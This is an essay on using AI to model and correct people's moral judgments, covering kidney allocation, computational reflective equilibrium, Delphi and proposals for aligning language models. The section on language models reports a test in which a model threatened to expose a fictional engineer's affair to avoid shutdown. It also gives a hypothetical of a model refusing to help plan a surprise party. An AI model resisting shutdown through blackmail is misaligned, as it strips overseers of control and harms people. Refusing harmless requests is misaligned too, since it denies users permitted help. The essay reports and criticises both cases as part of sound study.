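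Researchers can test this correction by having the program predict how a new group will choose after reading about dialysis, then giving the group that information and asking them to choose. But somebody has to select the information. A leaflet about the causes of addiction might make people more sympathetic to heavy drinkers, while one about patients who died waiting might make them less sympathetic, even if both are entirely true. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg require the new information to be relevant and the participants to see it as relevant. This excludes gossip about the patients but does not settle which leaflet to use.

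Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest detecting confusion by varying the number of features they describe. If someone gives drinking little weight when patients differ in three ways but a great deal when they differ in nine, the extra details may have overwhelmed them. In that case, the program should predict the choice they would make with fewer details. But the details may also have given them a good reason to care more about drinking, and the researchers admit that these explanations can be hard to tell apart.

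The two corrections can conflict, because correcting for ignorance favours the judgment people make with more information, while correcting for confusion may favour the one they make with less. Researchers could separate the explanations by giving people all nine features again, with plenty of time and a clear layout. If drinking still mattered as much, confusion would be a less likely explanation.

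People's verdicts also change with the order or wording of a case. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose predicting what someone would say after seeing both versions. They describe all these suggestions as rough, and they had not tested all of them.

### Whether a patient's drinking should count

Bias is harder to correct because its definition contains a moral claim. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call a judgment biased if it results from a cognitive bias or from a feature that "should not affect" it. An experiment can show that a feature such as drinking affects people's choices, but not whether it should.

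Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that some people find it unfair to count alcohol abuse against a patient, although most of their respondents thought it should count. One reason might be that alcoholism is an illness. People who hold that view would see marking down heavy drinkers as a prejudice that the program should remove, but the majority would see nothing to correct.

The scores from Freedman and colleagues' kidney study show how much depends on this. They imply that about 70 per cent of people would choose a young light drinker with skin cancer in remission, who scored 0.236, over a young heavy drinker without cancer. If the modeller treats the influence of drinking as a bias and gives both patients a light drinker's score, the second patient's score rises from 0.103 to 1. The prediction for the first patient falls to

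0.236 / (0.236 + 1) = 0.19

or 19 per cent. The modeller's view about drinking has reversed the result, although none of the raters has changed their mind.

The survey is meant to keep the modeller's view out of the decision. If most people say that drinking should count, it stays in the model. But a majority can share a prejudice. If most respondents in a town thought that being Roma should count against a patient, the survey would list it as relevant. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that a consensus gives a reason to exclude features such as race, and that they could also be excluded on other grounds. That town would have no such consensus, so the modeller would need the other grounds. Using them would surely be right, but the modeller would be relying on a moral principle that did not come from the survey.

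The modeller could also hold each rater to their own standards. If someone says that drinking should not count but regularly passes over heavy drinkers, the program could remove drinking from its model of that person and leave the other raters' models unchanged. This lets the modeller avoid taking a side on drinking, but it assumes that a person's general statements are more trustworthy than their particular choices, which reflective equilibrium does not assume. On seeing the pattern, the person might decide that drinking matters after all, and the modeller can find out only by showing them the conflict and asking.

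Deleting a feature may also fail to remove its influence. A program that is not given patients' race can still use their postal codes, which are correlated with race and wealth. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest checking whether black and white patients have the same chance of getting a kidney when their other features are equal. This check requires data about race, so the researchers still have to collect it.

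### Computational reflective equilibrium

Awad and colleagues propose a more general method called computational reflective equilibrium. Researchers write moral principles as logic, formulas or program code, and measure moral intuitions by surveying representative samples of experts and the public. They compare the two on real, simulated or deliberately extreme test cases, using measures such as accuracy and bias. When a principle and an intuition conflict, they change or abandon one of them and test again.

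In their main example, a program gives priority to patients in better general health. An evaluation finds that this seemingly reasonable criterion disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses. The researchers then adjust the program and evaluate it again.

A hypothetical example shows why the adjustment is difficult. Suppose 100 poorer and 100 better-off patients need kidneys, but only 100 kidneys are available. Apart from their kidneys, 40 of the poorer patients and 60 of the better-off ones are healthy. If healthy patients come first, the poorer group gets 40 kidneys and the better-off group gets 60. This allocation would pass the check that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest for race, because rich and poor patients in equal health have equal chances. Giving each group 50 kidneys would mean passing over ten healthy better-off patients for ten less healthy poorer ones.

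The public told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg that health should count and wealth should not. The researchers cannot fully respect both judgments, because health and wealth are correlated. The surveys reveal this conflict but do not show which judgment should take priority. In the formal model of reflective equilibrium, numerical weights settle such conflicts. Awad and colleagues instead leave them to "collective reflection and cooperative scientific work".

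Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves much undecided. Experts and the public disagreed about the role of age in rules for self-driving cars, and about who should get vaccines and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers suggest several responses. Public opinion could break ties between moral theories, or rule out policies that people would refuse to accept. Experts could also try to persuade the public, by informing people or through more intensive education. A team that preferred education would keep more of the experts' principles than a team that let the public break ties, even with the same survey results.

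Awad and colleagues also warn that the researchers most likely to dominate the field come mainly from rich, educated, Western democracies, and that the method may neglect moral ideas that are hard to express in code. They call their account preliminary and say the practical steps "remain to be determined".

### Proposals for language models

Developers often train a language model to behave as people want by collecting human ratings of its answers or by giving it written principles. Reflective equilibrium seems a natural way to combine the two.

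Yi, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, propose but do not build a scheme they call equilibrium alignment, in which a model follows a list of high-priority principles while learning a second set of values from users' feedback. The learned values let it adapt to different cultures, and the principles stop it from absorbing users' prejudices. However, the scheme has no rule for changing a principle when the learned values conflict with it, so users' judgments never correct the principles. Yi and colleagues say only that researchers should keep updating the ethical framework as they observe the effects of AI on society.

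Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, makes a similar complaint about constitutional AI. As he describes it, developers train the model to conform to a fixed list of principles. Suppose a constitution says "never help anyone deceive another person", and the model refuses to help plan a surprise party. Most people would think the refusal silly. Brophy wants such cases to be able to change the constitution as well as the model. He suggests a program that scores how well the model's verdicts cohere with the constitution and with ethical theories. Persistent conflicts would trigger a review of the constitution under human supervision.

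A low score would not show what to change. Brophy discusses a 2025 test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid shutdown. Blackmail conflicts with any sensible constitution, but nobody would respond by weakening the rule against it. The surprise party case is a reason to change the constitution because people's considered judgments support helping, not because a model's behaviour conflicted with the rule. A review therefore needs human judgments about the disputed cases, and someone has to decide whose judgments to use. Brophy calls his suggested mechanisms preliminary and reports no tests of them.

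### What researchers have built

Several systems from 2026 implement parts of these ideas. *Reflect* (2026) describes a method that needs no extra training, in which a language model answers a question with a constitution in its context, checks in ordinary language whether the answer conforms to each principle, and revises it if necessary. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes how to train models to reason this way about unfamiliar principles. Across five models, the trained versions won 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of comparisons against just putting the principles in the model's instructions, and 66.8 to 86.9 per cent against prompting the model to reflect on the principles step by step.

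Both methods do well at following principles, but the user supplies the principles and the model changes its answers to fit them. If a principle is flawed, following it more faithfully can make the model's answers worse. For example, a model that followed the rule about deception more faithfully would refuse to help with more surprise parties.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) is closer to reflective equilibrium. It treats equilibrium as the end point of a search for coherence and provides algorithms that run on language models. It reports improvements in accuracy and truthfulness, which do not show that the same search would improve moral judgments. Alizadeh and colleagues' search for coherent labels does deal with moral claims, but they measured its success by agreement with human labels, so their results cannot show that the model was right to reject a human label.

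GenEth, the 2014 program that learns rules from ethicists' verdicts, comes closer to adjusting both the rules and the verdicts. When the program finds a conflict, the ethicist decides whether to change the description of the cases or withdraw a verdict, though only for a handful of cases at a time.

Researchers have collected features and people's choices in kidney allocation and fitted models to them. The 2026 kidney study also trained language models on people's choices. These studies test how well models predict those choices. Nobody can test a fully corrected model this way, because no ideal observer is available to rate the held-out cases. Researchers can test the correction for ignorance by informing people, but they cannot test whether a patient's drinking should count.

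### From description to prescription

Delphi's designers describe it as a model of descriptive ethics, so its outputs should be read as predictions of what people would say. Talat and colleagues reject this defence, arguing that a moral judgment is by nature a claim about how things ought to be, so a program that produces moral judgments cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. They also quote the designers as writing that Delphi can "reason about equity and inclusion" and that machines need a moral textbook. A program that only described opinion would not need such a textbook. Delphi's website did warn users not to use its outputs as advice.

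The argument holds for Delphi's outputs but not for all prediction. A pollster who reports that 70 per cent of people think an act wrong has not condemned the act. Delphi returned "it's wrong", without saying who thought so or how many disagreed. If it had returned "about 70 per cent of these mostly white American raters would call this wrong", the output would have been a description that a survey could refute. Some users would still have treated the majority view as correct, but the output would not have presented it as correct.

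Correcting the judgments makes the descriptive defence harder to maintain. "People would say this if they knew about dialysis" is still a prediction, but "people would say this if they were unbiased" is a prediction only if "bias" means something the raters themselves reject. Once the modeller adds a view about which features should count, the output partly reflects that view. Delphi's designers added such a view when they counted every disagreement with their statements about human rights as bias and trained Delphi to disagree less. They had good moral reasons, but the change made Delphi less purely a description of its raters' judgments.

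Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgments, and consider it a category error to treat morality like the weight of an ox. When people at a contest guessed an ox's weight, the average guess was close to the true weight, which anyone could check with a scale. Philosophers who believe in moral truths would dispute that this is a category error, but they have no comparable way to check an average either. Diversity of opinion is a further difficulty, because a set of instructions that contained conflicting answers would contradict itself, even though a description of public opinion should contain them.

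Talat and colleagues think a society's ethics develops through argument. Their deepest worry is that people cannot argue with a program that gives no reasons and bears no responsibility. Delphi recombined the verdicts of people who did not know about the result and had no control over it. Talat and colleagues imagine such a model embedded in an autonomous system, where the people it affects would struggle to challenge a decision. They conclude that such models are unsafe however accurate they become, and would prefer safety features that, like a seat belt, need no moral judgment.

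This is a prediction about how people will use such models, and so far the evidence is mixed. Delphi provoked much public argument, as Talat and colleagues acknowledge. But the public could see Delphi's answers and look for mistakes, which they couldn't do with a component hidden in a car or a hospital's software. Seat belts also don't help a surgeon decide which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg leave that decision to the surgeon and treat disagreement with the program as a reason to reconsider or consult a colleague. This answers part of the objection, provided that a tired surgeon does reconsider rather than simply follow the program.

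### Hand methods and learned models

Philosophers who systematise moral judgments by hand also decide which ones to discard, so learned models should be compared with their work rather than with a neutral procedure.

| | Hand methods, such as Sidgwick's or reflective equilibrium | Learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | Perhaps dozens, each examined closely | Thousands or millions, most given quickly |
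| Openness of assumptions | Arguments are open to readers, but the choice of cases and judges may go unexplained | Researchers can publish features, data and code, but not everything a model absorbed from earlier text |
| Ability to revise judgments | A person can give up a judgment or a principle and explain why | Fitting preserves judgments, and the modeller has to add any corrections |
| Who can contest the result | Anyone who can follow the argument and get a hearing | Mainly people with access to the data and the skill to use them |

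Having more judgments helps, but it is easy to overstate how much. A rating usually records a reaction to a few lines of text. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper, so a million ratings of short descriptions may all miss the same thing. Sidgwick considered far fewer cases, but he could ask what the dying aunt would have wanted and change the case to see whether her wishes mattered.

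Neither approach is always more transparent than the other. Sidgwick explained why he rejected the promise rule but not how he knew the common-sense view of it, whereas the kidney researchers can say exactly how many people mentioned each feature. A large language model is less transparent than either, because nobody can trace a verdict to the texts that influenced it.

Hand methods are better for deciding what to revise, but a program can carry out a revision more reliably. Someone who decides that drinking should not count may forget this when the next heavy drinker seems especially irresponsible. A program with a readable model can apply the change to every pair of patients and list the choices it reverses. If some of those reversals seem clearly wrong, the person has a reason to reconsider the change.

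Surveys include people who would never publish a reply to Sidgwick, but they do not give those people a way to object to what the modeller does with their answers. The patients affected may not have taken part in the survey. Talat and colleagues note that European Union law gives people some rights to challenge automated decisions. To use such a right, a heavy drinker who did not get a kidney would need to know how much drinking had counted and who had decided that it should. A hospital could make this possible by publishing the fitted and corrected predictions side by side, with the reason for each correction. In the example of the two young patients, anyone could then see that the prediction had changed from 70 per cent to 19 because of a moral view about drinking.
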